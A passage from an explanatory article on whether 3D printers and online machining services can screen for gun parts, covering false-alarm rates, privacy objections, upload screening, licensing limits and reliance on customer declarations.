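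False alarms could be a serious problem even for a good detector. Suppose that 10 in every million print jobs are gun parts, and the software catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everything else. It would catch nine gun parts and block about 10,000 harmless jobs, so about one blocked job in 1,100 would be a gun part. For even half of the blocked jobs to be gun parts, the software could wrongly flag no more than about nine jobs in a million. The true share of gun parts is unknown but surely small. A high score on a test set made up half of guns would therefore be a poor guide to how often the software would block ordinary users' harmless jobs.

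Makers' groups object that the rules would burden schools, small businesses and hobbyists for the sake of a few criminals, who could use an older printer or replace the software on a new one. Many printers run open-source software that anybody can modify, and a rule against tampering could make ordinary modifications illegal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also warns about surveillance and censorship. A cheap printer may not have the computing power to analyze every file, so it might send files to the manufacturer's servers, including a company's unreleased designs. Once every printer has a blocking system, others may want to use it for different purposes, such as stopping customers from printing spare parts.

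I think screening would probably stop some people with little skill from printing a well-known design, which has some value because they may include teenagers and impulsive buyers. It would do much less against anyone determined. Checking files at the site that shares them would affect fewer innocent users. Thingiverse, a large file-sharing site, agreed in 2025 to screen uploads for guns after pressure from the Manhattan district attorney. Its program can examine the original 3D model, and a person can review doubtful cases, but it doesn't cover files shared elsewhere.

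A shape detector cannot determine whether a part is legal to print, because the same receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself, may be legal for a licensed manufacturer to print and a crime for someone else. A machinist could ask to see the license, but a printer would have to check the user's identity, location and license, or else block licensed manufacturers too.

Guns are also easier to refuse automatically than most dangerous parts, because someone can at least compile a list of known gun designs. No such list exists for weak hangers or undersized beams, since a dangerous beam looks much like a safe one and the danger depends on the load it will carry.

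### Ordering a part online

Online machining services such as Xometry and Protolabs can quote a price from an uploaded 3D model, often within minutes. Their software checks the model for features that are difficult or expensive to make, such as very thin walls or deep, narrow pockets. These checks keep the service from accepting a part it can't machine, but they don't establish what the part is for.

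When deciding whether to refuse a part, fabrication services rely heavily on what customers tell them. Their terms commonly restrict weapon parts and ask customers to declare designs that fall under export controls, which limit who may see or make certain military items. Declaring such a design leads to a closer review, but a dishonest customer can describe a gun part as a bracket. An employee or machinist may still look at the order and question it before cutting starts.

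Xometry passes many orders to independent shops, where the machinist may see a drawing of one part without knowing what the rest of the assembly looks like or who will use it. He can still turn the job down, but he has less reason to be suspicious than a local machinist whose customer walks in with the broken original. If a shop automates the quote, the program and the loading of the machine, the part may be made without anyone looking at the drawing. The service could keep some human review by asking customers what a part will hold or contain, and sending worrying answers to a person with the authority to cancel the order.
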